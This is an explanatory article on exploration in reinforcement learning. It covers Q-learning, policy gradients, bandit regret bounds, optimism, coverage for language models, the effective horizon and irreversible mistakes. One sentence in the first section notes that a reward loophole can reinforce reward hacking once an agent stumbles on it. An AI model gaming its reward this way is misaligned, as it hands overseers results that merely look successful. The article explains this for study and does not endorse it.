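# Exploration in reinforcement learning: how it shapes what agents experience, learn and pursue

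## What exploration is and why learning by reward depends on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent has to try an action to find out what it brings, because nobody tells it which action was correct. The idea is older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals come to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction, and by the early 1950s engineers were building maze-running machines that learned by trial and error.

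Exploration means taking actions other than those the agent currently rates best, or varying its behaviour, so that it encounters outcomes it would otherwise miss. Exploitation means taking the action it currently rates best. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out that a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, unlike other machine learning systems, and that this often limits how well it ends up performing. An agent that has visited only a small part of its environment knows only that part, but exploring the rest takes time it could spend collecting rewards it already knows how to get.

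### The vocabulary, in one small task

The course notes in MIT's *Reinforcement Learning* describe a simple task in which a robot stands at the start of a hallway. If it moves left, it gets a reward of 1 and returns to the start. If it moves right, it heads down the hallway and earns nothing until the tenth step, when it receives 1,000 and then returns to the start.

The robot's position, numbered 0 to 9, is the state. Left and right are the actions. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some point onward, usually with later rewards counted for less:

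G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If each trip back to the start ends one attempt, or episode, and γ is 0.9, then going left has a return of 1 and walking the whole hallway has a return of 0.9⁹ × 1,000, or about 387. With γ below about 0.46, going left would be the better choice. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, calls an agent with γ = 0 completely myopic.

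The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. At γ = 0.9, the best policy for the robot is to go right every time, but it can't learn this until it has reached the end of the hallway.

### Why an untried action teaches nothing

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of every Q(s, a) and corrects the estimates from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

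Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Each step changes only the table entry for the action the agent took.

If all the robot's estimates start at 0, α is 1 and its first move is left, Q(0, left) becomes 1 and Q(0, right) stays at 0. A robot that always takes its highest-rated action will then go left forever, because only a step to the right could correct the 0. Correcting it would take ten trips down the hallway. In the MIT notes' worked example, the first trip changes only the estimate at position 9, to 1,000. The second raises the estimate at position 8 to 900, and the tenth raises the estimate at the start to 387. Until then, the robot has to act against its own estimates each time it sets off. Variants that pass a reward back over many steps at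 once need fewer trips, but they still need at least one to learn from.

Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Any exploration strategy that meets the first condition will do.

Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, give the standard formula. With θ for the adjustable parameters of the policy π and J(θ) for its expected return, the direction of steepest improvement is

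∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In words: run the policy, look at the actions it took, and make each of them more probable in proportion to the return that followed. The average E runs over the policy's own behaviour, and this is where exploration enters. For the robot's choice at the start, with one adjustable preference per action and a robot that always walks on once it has entered the hallway, the expected push towards "right" works out as

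π(right) × π(left) × [ Q(right) − Q(left) ]

The bracketed term is about 386. If the policy goes right 1% of the time, the push is about 3.8. If it goes right one time in a million, the push is about 0.0004. If it never goes right, the push is zero, however much the hallway is worth.

Actual training uses sampled attempts, which makes rare actions even harder to learn. A batch of 100 attempts by the 1% policy has a 37% chance of containing no step to the right. Many methods for language models, including the widely used GRPO, compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If every attempt in the group went left and earned 1, every difference from the average is 0 and the policy does not change.

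The probabilities of untried actions can still change indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making "left" more likely makes "right" less likely, and in a neural network an adjustment for one state also affects others. Neither effect provides information about what the untried action would have led to. The policy therefore partly determines its own training data, because it selects the actions that lead to the states and rewards used to update it. The rest depends on the environment and on the tasks and starting points that designers choose. Likewise, a loophole in the reward can directly reinforce reward hacking, meaning high reward by unintended means, only after the agent has stumbled on it.

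### An unlucky first try

Random rewards create a subtler trap than the one in the hallway, where rewards involve no chance. The simplest example is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and nothing else changes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on 50% of tries, option B gives 1 on 80% of tries, and both give 0 otherwise. Their true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8.

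Suppose the agent tries each option once, and A gives a reward but B does not. This happens in one run in ten (0.5 × 0.2). If the agent rates options by their average reward so far, A is rated 1 and B is rated 0, so a purely greedy agent now takes A. A's average will sink towards 0.5 but can never fall to 0, because it includes the first success. The agent therefore never takes B again, B's average stays at 0, and more experience does not correct the mistake. The agent loses an average of 0.3 reward per choice, or about 300 over a thousand choices. Researchers call this kind of loss, measured against always acting optimally, regret.

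Epsilon-greedy is the usual first remedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes its best-rated action, and with probability ε it picks at random among all its actions. At ε = 0.1, the trapped agent takes B on 5% of its choices. There is a 0.64 probability that the next two tries of B both give a reward, which would raise B's average to 0.67 after roughly 40 choices, when A's average is near 0.5. B would then be the best-rated option, and the agent would take it 95% of the time. If B's next tries don't both give a reward, the agent keeps sampling both options and corrects the error later. Because the agent also keeps taking A occasionally after B is rated best, its average reward settles at 0.785 instead of 0.8 if ε stays at 0.1, so practitioners often shrink ε as training goes on.

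The trap is common in less tidy cases. In a standard simulation of 2,000 randomly generated ten-option problems, with 1,000 choices in each, the greedy rule found the best option in only about a third of the problems. It earned a reward of about 1 per choice, when 1.55 was possible.

Greedy choice does less harm in some settings. If each option always gives the same reward, trying each one once is enough to find the best. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that with very many options, a greedy learner gets a form of "free exploration": its total loss grows more slowly than the number of choices it makes, although other methods have better guarantees. Roughly, the learner lowers its estimate of an option that disappoints and turns to others. Unlike the two-option agent, it has so many that at least one is likely to be good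 and not disappoint.

### Where exploration comes from

Exploration can come from random actions, as in epsilon-greedy, or from a policy that spreads probability across actions and samples from them. Such a policy commonly gives each action a score z and makes its probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. If one of two actions scores 2 points higher than the other, the policy chooses the lower-scoring one 12% of the time at τ = 1, 27% at τ = 2, and under 2% at τ = 0.5.

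Training tends to sharpen such a policy, so designers often add an entropy term to the objective. Policy entropy measures how spread out the choices are:

H = − Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy H is 0.69 for an even split between two actions, 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split, and 0 for a policy that always does the same thing. The entropy term rewards the agent for keeping H high. Yang and colleagues say its weight is difficult to set because too small a weight doesn't stop the policy from settling into a single behaviour, and too large a weight leaves the agent acting at random.

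Even a greedy agent explores if its initial estimates are high. For example, both bandit options might start with an estimate of 2, more than either can ever give, with each result moving that option's estimate halfway to the reward. If A gives a reward of 1 on its first try and B gives nothing, their estimates drop to 1.5 and 1. The next time A fails, its estimate falls below 1 and the agent returns to B, so an unlucky first try no longer rules B out for good. This effect fades as the estimates fall, so it helps little if the rewards change later.

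These methods differ greatly in how far they can take the robot. In a version of the hallway where the robot can turn back at any position, it may learn that turning back leads to the sure reward of 1. With ε = 0.1, it then steps right only by random deviation, with a probability of 0.05 per step, and takes ten such steps in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. Amin and colleagues describe a variant that repeats a random action for a random number of steps, so one random choice can take the robot to the end. High initial estimates would also lead the robot onward, because each untried step looks better than the known reward. The survey separates undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone, from directed exploration, which uses the agent's record of where it has been or what it cannot yet predict. Exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching new or poorly predicted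 states, are directed.

### How a language model fits

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably because the model does what a policy does. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Yang and colleagues match the other parts of reinforcement learning to language models as follows, shown here beside the robot example.

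| Term | Hallway robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position in the hallway | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Left or right | The next token |
| Next state | New position | The same text with the token added |
| Reward | 1 at the left, 1,000 at the far end | Usually 0 until the end, then a score for the whole answer |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | Usually 1 |
| Episode | One trip back to the start | One complete response |

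Tool use fits the same framework. The model writes a command, such as a search or a click, as a sequence of tokens like any other text, and one can treat the whole command as a single larger action. The tool's output, which the model did not write, is then added to the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with or without tools.

A language model explores mostly by sampling. If it always took its most probable token, it would give the same answer to the same prompt each time, and training would have nothing to compare. Sampling at a moderate temperature produces different rollouts, some of which earn more reward than others. A language model starts from a far better position than the robot because its earlier training on text already makes sensible continuations more likely. But sampling mostly produces outputs the model was already fairly likely to write.

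Yang and colleagues stress two weaknesses. First, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If each step goes right 80% of the time, only about 1% of rollouts get twenty steps in a row right. As in the hallway example, the reward is at the far end and there are many places to go wrong along the way. Second, varying the tokens doesn't necessarily vary the approach. A model can produce a hundred differently worded solutions that all follow the same plan, and if the plan is wrong, the hundred rollouts provide little more information than one.

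### Whose experience, and when

On-policy methods learn from data that the current policy produced. Off-policy methods can learn from data that another policy produced, such as an older version of the agent, a human or a stronger model. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the next action that looks best, whatever the agent does next. SARSA, its on-policy relative, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is random.

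The difference can change what an agent learns from the same kind of exploration. Yang and colleagues use the textbook example of a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, with a large penalty for falling. Q-learning settles on the path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never makes a random move. SARSA settles on a longer path farther from the cliff, because its estimates include the occasional random step over the edge. As long as both agents keep exploring, the Q-learning agent earns less reward.

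Off-policy learning lets a policy learn from data that other policies collected, but it still depends on what those policies tried. Policy-gradient methods usually correct for the difference between policies by weighting each action by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take it than the policy that collected the data. These weights can vary enough to make training unstable, and they cannot make up for actions missing from the data. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how well the data, or the starting policy, includes the states and actions that a good policy would use.

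Trying things out during training also differs from looking for information after training. Murphy distinguishes the agent's internal state, which updates with every new observation, from its policy's parameters, which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. After training, the internal state can keep updating while the parameters stay fixed. The agent may open a file, run a test or ask a question because its fixed policy rates that as the best next action, given what it does not yet know. It is then exploiting a learned habit of seeking information, even if it looks curious from outside. Training can instil this habit deliberately. Amin and colleagues include methods in which an agent practises on many tasks until it adapts quickly to a new one. Facing two unfamiliar slot machines, such an agent might try each several times and then settle on one with no change to its parameters.

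An odd action by a deployed system is, on its own, poor evidence of how that system explored in training. The action may be a learned search for information, or it may be chance, because deployed language models usually still sample their tokens. If the system continues to learn from its users, the action may be exploration in the full sense.

Proofs, experiments and reports from live systems provide evidence about different parts of the subject. Proofs can establish how many tries a learner needs, or that no learner could manage with fewer, in every environment that meets their assumptions. Experiments that change the exploration and keep the rest of the training fixed can test whether exploration affects what a particular agent learns or which goals it ends up pursuing. Their results apply most directly to the agents and tasks tested. Reports from live systems can show that a behaviour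 occurs in ordinary use and what harm it caused. They are much weaker evidence on whether exploration was the cause, because there is seldom a second copy of the system that explored less to compare with.

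## Proofs about how much exploration is needed

Bandit problems are the simplest setting for asking how much exploration an agent needs, because a choice affects the agent's reward and what it learns but not which choices it faces next. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on 50% of tries, option B gives a reward of 1 on 60%, and both give 0 otherwise. An agent makes 10,000 choices without knowing either rate. Always choosing B would earn a total of 6,000 on average. Each choice of A lowers the expected total by 0.1, so an agent that picks at random, choosing A about half the time, earns about 500 less.

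That shortfall is the regret. Write μ* for the average reward of the best option, Δₐ for the gap between μ* and the average reward of option a, and Nₐ(n) for the number of times the agent chooses a in its first n plays. Then

R(n) = Σ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(n)]

and working out the regret comes down to counting plays of the worse options.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no generally reliable rule can keep this count below a certain rate of growth. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give the version for rewards of 0 or 1. For every worse option a, as n grows,

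lim inf E[Nₐ(n)] / ln n ≥ 1 / KL(μₐ, μ*)

where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell results with success rate p from results with success rate q. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.0204. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the bound's leading term is 9.21/0.0204, or about 451 plays of A, reducing total reward by about 45. For the easier pair in the previous section, with rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the leading term is only about 41 plays.

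The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an option too early. In a hypothetical second world where B still pays 60% of the time but A pays slightly more than B, m tries of A could still produce a success rate near 50% by bad luck, with a probability of roughly exp(−0.0204m). An agent that abandons A after such a run loses a little on every later play, so its loss is proportional to n. To keep the expected loss small, the probability of this mistake has to shrink roughly like 1/n, which requires m to be about ln n / 0.0204. After 451 tries, the probability is about one in 10,000.

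The bound covers only "consistent" rules, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n whatever the success rates are. This restriction is necessary because a rule that always chooses B has no regret in this example, although it would lose 0.1 on every play if the two rates were swapped.

The bound also describes long-run growth, so 451 is not a strict minimum for a run of 10,000 plays. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the agent has too few results to tell the options apart, and logarithmically only later. In some of their simulations, regret stayed well below the "lower bound" for as long as they could run them. With rates of 0.5 and 0.51, the formula's leading term is about 46,000 plays of the worse option, more than the 10,000 plays in the whole run. It is safer to read the formula as a growth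 rate. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, each tenfold increase in the length of the run eventually requires about 113 more tries of A.

### Rules that come close to the bound

Lai and Robbins also introduced the upper confidence bound, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts. A rule of this type rates each option by the highest average reward that is still plausible given its results, and then chooses the option with the highest rating. In UCB1, a simple version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analysed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the rating after t plays is

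average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The second term is a margin for error. It shrinks when the agent tries the option and creeps up when the agent neglects it.

The proof that UCB1 works asks how A could ever get the higher rating. Either B's average is below its true value by more than B's margin, or A's average is above its true value by more than A's margin, or A's margin is still more than half the gap between the options. The first two cases need unusual luck, and over the whole run they add fewer than five expected plays of A. The third cannot happen once A has had 8 ln n / Δ² tries. The expected number of plays of A is therefore at most

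8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 plays this comes to about 7,370, which is worse than the 5,000 plays that random choice would give A. The proof is useful because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of plays, so it falls below the random-choice figure in long enough runs, and because the guarantee holds for any run length and any rewards between 0 and 1.

A narrower margin gives a much better guarantee. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) shows that a margin of √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / 2N) lowers the leading term to ln n / 2Δ², or about 460 plays. Suppose that after 1,000 plays the agent has tried B 800 times with an average of 0.6, and A 200 times with an average of 0.5. Leaving out the small ln ln t term, B's rating is 0.666 and A's is 0.631, so the agent chooses B. If the averages don't change, B's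 margin shrinks and A's grows until the agent returns to A at around play 2,600.

Garivier and Cappé's own rule, KL-UCB, replaces the margin with one based on the KL divergence and matches the Lai-Robbins bound for rewards of 0 or 1. The improvement is largest when success rates are near 0 or 1. With success rates of 0.05 and 0.1, the leading term falls from 1,842 plays to 551.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating medical treatments, reaches the same rate with a different method. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's possible success rates. This distribution starts flat and narrows as results come in, and after S successes in N tries it is Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1). On each play the agent draws one random value from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw.

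In the unlucky start from the previous section, one try of A succeeded and one try of B failed. A greedy agent never chooses B again. Under Thompson sampling, B has a one-in-six chance of being chosen on the next play, because both distributions are still wide. With the later record of 100 successes in 200 tries for A and 480 in 800 for B, A's draw is higher than B's only about 0.5% of the time. Thompson sampling explores less as evidence builds up, without a preset schedule.

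Thompson sampling is simple, but its regret was difficult to bound because a random draw for the best option can be low even when the agent has plenty of data. Low draws could keep the best option from being chosen for long stretches, but Kaufmann and colleagues show that such stretches are rare enough for the leading term of its regret to match the Lai-Robbins bound. In their simulations of two-option problems over 10,000 plays, Thompson sampling had lower regret than both standard UCB and KL-UCB.

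The table compares the leading terms for A and B at two run lengths. The epsilon-greedy row assumes that the agent already rates B higher.

| Rule | Plays of A in 10,000 | Plays of A in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 50,000 |
| UCB1 (proved maximum) | 7,370 | 11,050 |
| UCB with the narrower margin | 460 | 690 |
| KL-UCB and Thompson sampling | 451 | 677 |

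Epsilon-greedy seems to perform reasonably well over shorter runs, but with a fixed ε its regret grows in proportion to n, the number of plays. Auer and colleagues prove that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/n restores logarithmic growth, provided the designer knows a lower bound on the gap between the best two options. In their tests on seven problems, this rule almost always did best when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly when it was badly tuned.

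All these guarantees concern averages. Garivier and Cappé point out that early bad luck can still make an agent neglect the best option for a very long time. This is unlikely, but regret in such a run is proportional to n. Someone who will run the agent only once may care more about that risk than about the average.

### Many steps: the combination lock

In a problem with many steps, the agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there. The classic guarantee here is the convergence theorem for Q-learning from the previous section, which Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992. It requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, that rewards be bounded, and that the learning rates for each state-action pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A learning rate of 1/k on the k-th try of a pair meets the last requirement.

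The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take. An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε meets the exploration condition in the hallway from the previous section, even in the version where the robot reaches the far end about once in ten trillion attempts. The agent is certain to converge there, but too slowly for the guarantee to be of practical use.

A combination lock shows how much the method of exploring can matter. The lock has 20 steps, each with one right action and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the attempt with no reward, and 20 right actions in a row open the lock for a reward of 1. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. Q-learning that starts with all estimates at 0 and breaks ties at random does no better before its first success, because every estimate stays at 0 until then.

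Now suppose that the agent can see which step it is at, remembers what ended each attempt, and prefers actions it has not tried. If the first action it tries at a step fails, the other must be right, and it takes that one on the next attempt. Each failure therefore reveals the right action for one step. There can be at most 20 failures, so the lock opens by attempt 21, or on attempt 11 on average if the combination is random.

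Memory helps only because each failure shows where the mistake was. The lock is much harder to open if every attempt runs for all 20 steps and the agent finds out only at the end whether the whole sequence was right. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that for problems like this, any learner, however it explores, may have to try about half of all possible sequences to have an even chance of success. For 20 steps, that is more than 500,000 attempts.

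### Optimism

The agent that opens the first lock in 21 attempts follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating anything unknown as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. Upper confidence bounds apply this principle to single choices. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends it to many steps. The agent builds a model of its environment from experience, assumes that every action it has not tried enough gives the maximum possible reward, and follows the best plan in that model. The plan leads either to rewards that really are high or to an action the agent has not tried enough. In the second case, the agent replaces the assumed reward with a measured one and plans again.

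Each state-action pair can turn out worse than the agent expected only a limited number of times, so the number of wasted steps is limited too. When nothing in the environment is random, R-max needs at most about S × A × T steps, for S states, A actions and attempts of length T. For the lock, which has 20 positions as states, that is 800 steps. Random attempts average about two steps each, so the random agent needs around two million steps.

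Randomness makes this harder, because one try no longer settles what an action does. UCRL, from Auer and Ronald Ortner in 2006, keeps a confidence interval for every reward and transition probability and plans for the most favourable environment that fits them all. Later theorists narrowed down how many attempts such problems require. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, gives the rate for finding, with high probability, a policy whose return is within a margin m of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

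S · A · H³ / m²

attempts, where H is the number of steps in each. No algorithm can improve on this rate across all finite problems.

Bounds of this kind are polynomial, meaning that the number of attempts required grows as a power of the problem's size, whereas random exploration can need a number that multiplies with every extra step. Polynomial bounds can still be very large. With S = 20, A = 2, H = 20 and m = 0.1, the formula gives 32 million attempts, more than random guessing needs on the 20-step lock, because the formula also has to cover environments far less orderly than a lock. The formula gives the smaller number on larger problems. For a 40-step lock it gives 512 million attempts, 16 times as many as for 20 steps, while random guessing needs about 1.1 trillion.

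The formula is also of little use when S is extremely large. For a language model, almost every new sentence is a state it has never been in. Theorists get around this by assuming that states share structure. If rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features, for instance, the bound is of order d³H⁴/m² and doesn't depend on the number of states. Steier warns against applying it to the features of an arbitrary neural network, which may not satisfy the assumption. The exploration bonuses used with deep networks, discussed in a later section, are also based on optimism but lack most of its guarantees. Optimism also relies on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes, so it is unsuitable where they are permanent.

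### What a fixed dataset has to contain

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try actions to find out what the data leave out. Suppose the data come from an agent that got the first six steps of the lock right and then always took the wrong action at step 7. A learner can work out the first seven correct actions from these data, but not the other 13, because 8,192 different locks would have produced the same records. Any sequence a learning method chooses can open only one of those locks.

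Theorists express coverage as a number, the concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form, it compares how often a good policy would take each action in each state with how often the data include it, and is the largest of these ratios. A good policy takes the final right action in every attempt at the lock, but data from random attempts include it only once in 1,048,576 attempts, so the coefficient is about a million. In the example with the error at step 7, it is infinite. Steier notes that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions, and that when the coefficient is finite but large, the amount of data needed grows with it, however simple the problem is otherwise.

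When an optimistic agent overrates an action online, it tries the action and discovers the mistake. An offline agent can't run that test, so the standard methods are pessimistic: they lower the estimated value of actions with little data and stay close to what the data support. Designers can also have the agent collect broad data in advance. In "reward-free" exploration, the agent collects data good enough for any reward function that someone might later specify, which requires an extra factor of S in the number of attempts.

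### The base model as a limit on exploration

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a language model's coverage as the probability that it places on high-quality responses. A model starts reinforcement learning with the coverage it gained in its earlier training on text. Coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of further training and of methods that sample many answers and keep the best. Training a model to predict the next token improves its coverage as a by-product.

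Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what poor coverage costs. Their learner can draw responses from the model and can ask for the reward of any response it has drawn. They count the two separately, because checking an answer (with a human judge, say) may be far more expensive than generating one. The target π* is the policy with the highest average reward after a penalty for straying from the base model π_ref. The coverage coefficient is

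C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y. If the target policy gives a correct proof with probability 0.5 and the base model gives it with probability one in a million, C is at least 500,000.

The main theorem is a lower bound on sampling. On some problems, the learner must draw roughly C samples, up to a ceiling that depends on the strength of the penalty, unless it asks for about as many rewards as there are possible responses. The proof uses problems with one good response among a huge number of useless ones. The learner can find the good response by sampling from the base model, which takes about C draws. It can also search through adjusted versions of the model for one that makes the good response likely, but this takes a number of draws exponential in the number of features.

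Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of reward queries. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, for which this number does not depend on C. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but queries rewards only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs did not. It uses these rewards to fit a reward estimate, then draws more responses, keeps those with high estimated reward, queries their rewards and refits the estimate. The number of samples still grows as a power of C, so the algorithm is efficient only if the base model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

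Many proposals change the training objective so that the model explores more, and then sample from the model as usual. A second theorem shows that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, no method of this type can be efficient in both the number of rewards it uses and its computation on every problem in the class. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because it filters samples as it draws them, so it can explore in ways that no single setting of the model's parameters could reproduce.

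Their last result applies to problems like the combination lock. Suppose the base model gives each right token a probability of one half and the target policy gives it a probability of 1. Over 20 tokens C is about a million, but the ratio for any single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues prove that if a learner can go back to a partial response and continue from there, the work it needs can depend on the ratio per token. They also assume that the target policy has the same token-by-token form as the base model. As with the 21 attempts at the lock, the learner saves work by keeping the part of the sequence that was right.

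These theorems are about a simplified model, equivalent to a network in which training adjusts only the last layer. The lower bounds matter beyond that case, but the algorithms depend on it. The framework also leaves out a common remedy, showing the learner solutions written by people or stronger models. Within the framework, reinforcement learning can reach a response that the base model almost never gives, but the learner may have to generate an enormous number of samples first. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested by experiments, such as those with pass@k, which a later section covers.

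### Why crude exploration often works anyway

Most of these bounds describe the hardest problem in a class. In the worst case, exploring through random deviations takes exponentially long, yet practitioners have trained agents to play many video games with little more than that. The theory therefore leaves out something about the problems people actually set agents.

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for it in 155 environments from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated games, and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They removed the randomness, shortened some of the games, and used a program to list every state, up to tens of millions in one environment, so that they could calculate the theoretical bounds exactly. Then they trained two widely used algorithms on each environment for five million steps. PPO, a policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy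 in 95 environments, and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, found one in 117.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could play perfectly by following a crude rule at each step, which is to take the action that would give the highest average return if every later action were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104 environments and in only 15 of the other 51.

The property alone is not enough to make a problem easy, because the lock has it too. After the right first action, random play opens the lock once in 524,288 tries, and after the wrong one it never does. The right action has the higher average, but an agent would need hundreds of thousands of tries to notice. So the measure that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, the effective horizon, also counts how much sampling it takes to see the difference. They define it through a simple algorithm. At each step the algorithm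 tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random play m times, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = min over k of [ k + log_A(m_k) ]

where m_k is the smallest m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. (This H is not the H of the earlier formula, which was the full number of steps.) The algorithm needs T² · A^H steps in total, so H takes the place that the full length T has in the worst case.

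For the lock, H is about 20, the full length, so the bound is as high as before. If every right action earns a reward of 1, H is close to 1 plus the logarithm of T. It stays that low even when all the rewards arrive together at the end, because an attempt with one more right action still scores higher. The lock is hard mainly because 19 right actions earn no more than none, rather than because the reward is delayed. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway fall in between, with an H of at most 10.2. Learning them should therefore take no more than about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ under the worst-case formula. Both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

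Across the environments that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the number of training steps was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For the best earlier bound, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.58. The bound for optimistic exploration had correlations of 0.26 and 0.31, which is unsurprising because neither algorithm explores optimistically. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

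In 86% of environments, the effective horizon with the best cut-off also correctly predicted whether an algorithm would succeed at all. That is a clear gain for PPO, where always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, but less impressive for DQN, where always predicting success would be right 75% of the time and two older bounds reached 85%. Results were also mixed when the researchers added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds and tried to predict how much they would speed up training. The effective horizon did better than its closest rival for PPO (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20) but worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

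The measure also has practical limits. Calculating it requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for tasks of practical interest, and it doesn't account for how a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Benchmarks are also easier than a typical task, since many are games that award points as the player makes progress.

A follow-up suggests that the main result was not due to removing the randomness, which could have made the problems artificially easy. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, put randomness back by giving every step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the environments, choosing the action that looked best under random play still came within 5% of the optimal return. They also built an algorithm that explores purely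 at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both solved, and it never succeeded where both had failed.

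## Exploring where some mistakes cannot be undone

The agent that opened the combination lock in 21 attempts could fail up to 20 times because each failure used up only one attempt. The same method would be useless on a lock that exploded after one wrong action. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on the agent getting another chance. Theorists often ensure this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state, some policy will bring the agent to any other state with probability 1. An agent that has done badly in such an environment can always return to an earlier state and do better.

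Other proofs get a similar effect by assuming that the agent returns to a starting point after each attempt, and a bandit problem has only one state. The convergence theorem for Q-learning also depends on the agent being able to revisit states, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in each one.

### A cliff with a way back

The cliff-walking task from the first section contains a hazard but is still ergodic. In the standard textbook version, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and the cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The Q-learning and SARSA agents both take a random action 10% of the time.

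Without random moves, Q-learning's path along the edge takes 13 steps and earns a return of −13, while SARSA's detour takes 17 steps and earns −17 if it follows the top row. With random moves, SARSA's return is around −25 per attempt and Q-learning's is around −50. A random action is equally likely to go in any of four directions, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall, and Q-learning falls on roughly one crossing in four.

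The best path therefore depends on how the agent explores. By a rough calculation, an agent that never stops exploring does better on the edge path only if it moves at random less than about 1% of the time. If both agents gradually stopped moving at random, both would end up on the edge path.

SARSA learned its detour from falls that it survived. If the first one had destroyed it, it would have learned nothing.

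### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons at every step. One button gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other permanently ends all reward. Nothing about the buttons shows which is which.

Whatever rule the agent follows, it presses the left button first with some probability p. Over n steps, it loses an average of at least p × n if the left button is fatal, and at least (1 − p) × n if the right button is. These two amounts add up to n, so at least one of them must be n/2 or more. For any rule, then, there is an arrangement of the buttons in which the agent loses, on average, at least half of the available reward, however long it runs. In a bandit problem, the agent would lose 1 by pressing the wrong button and could then switch.

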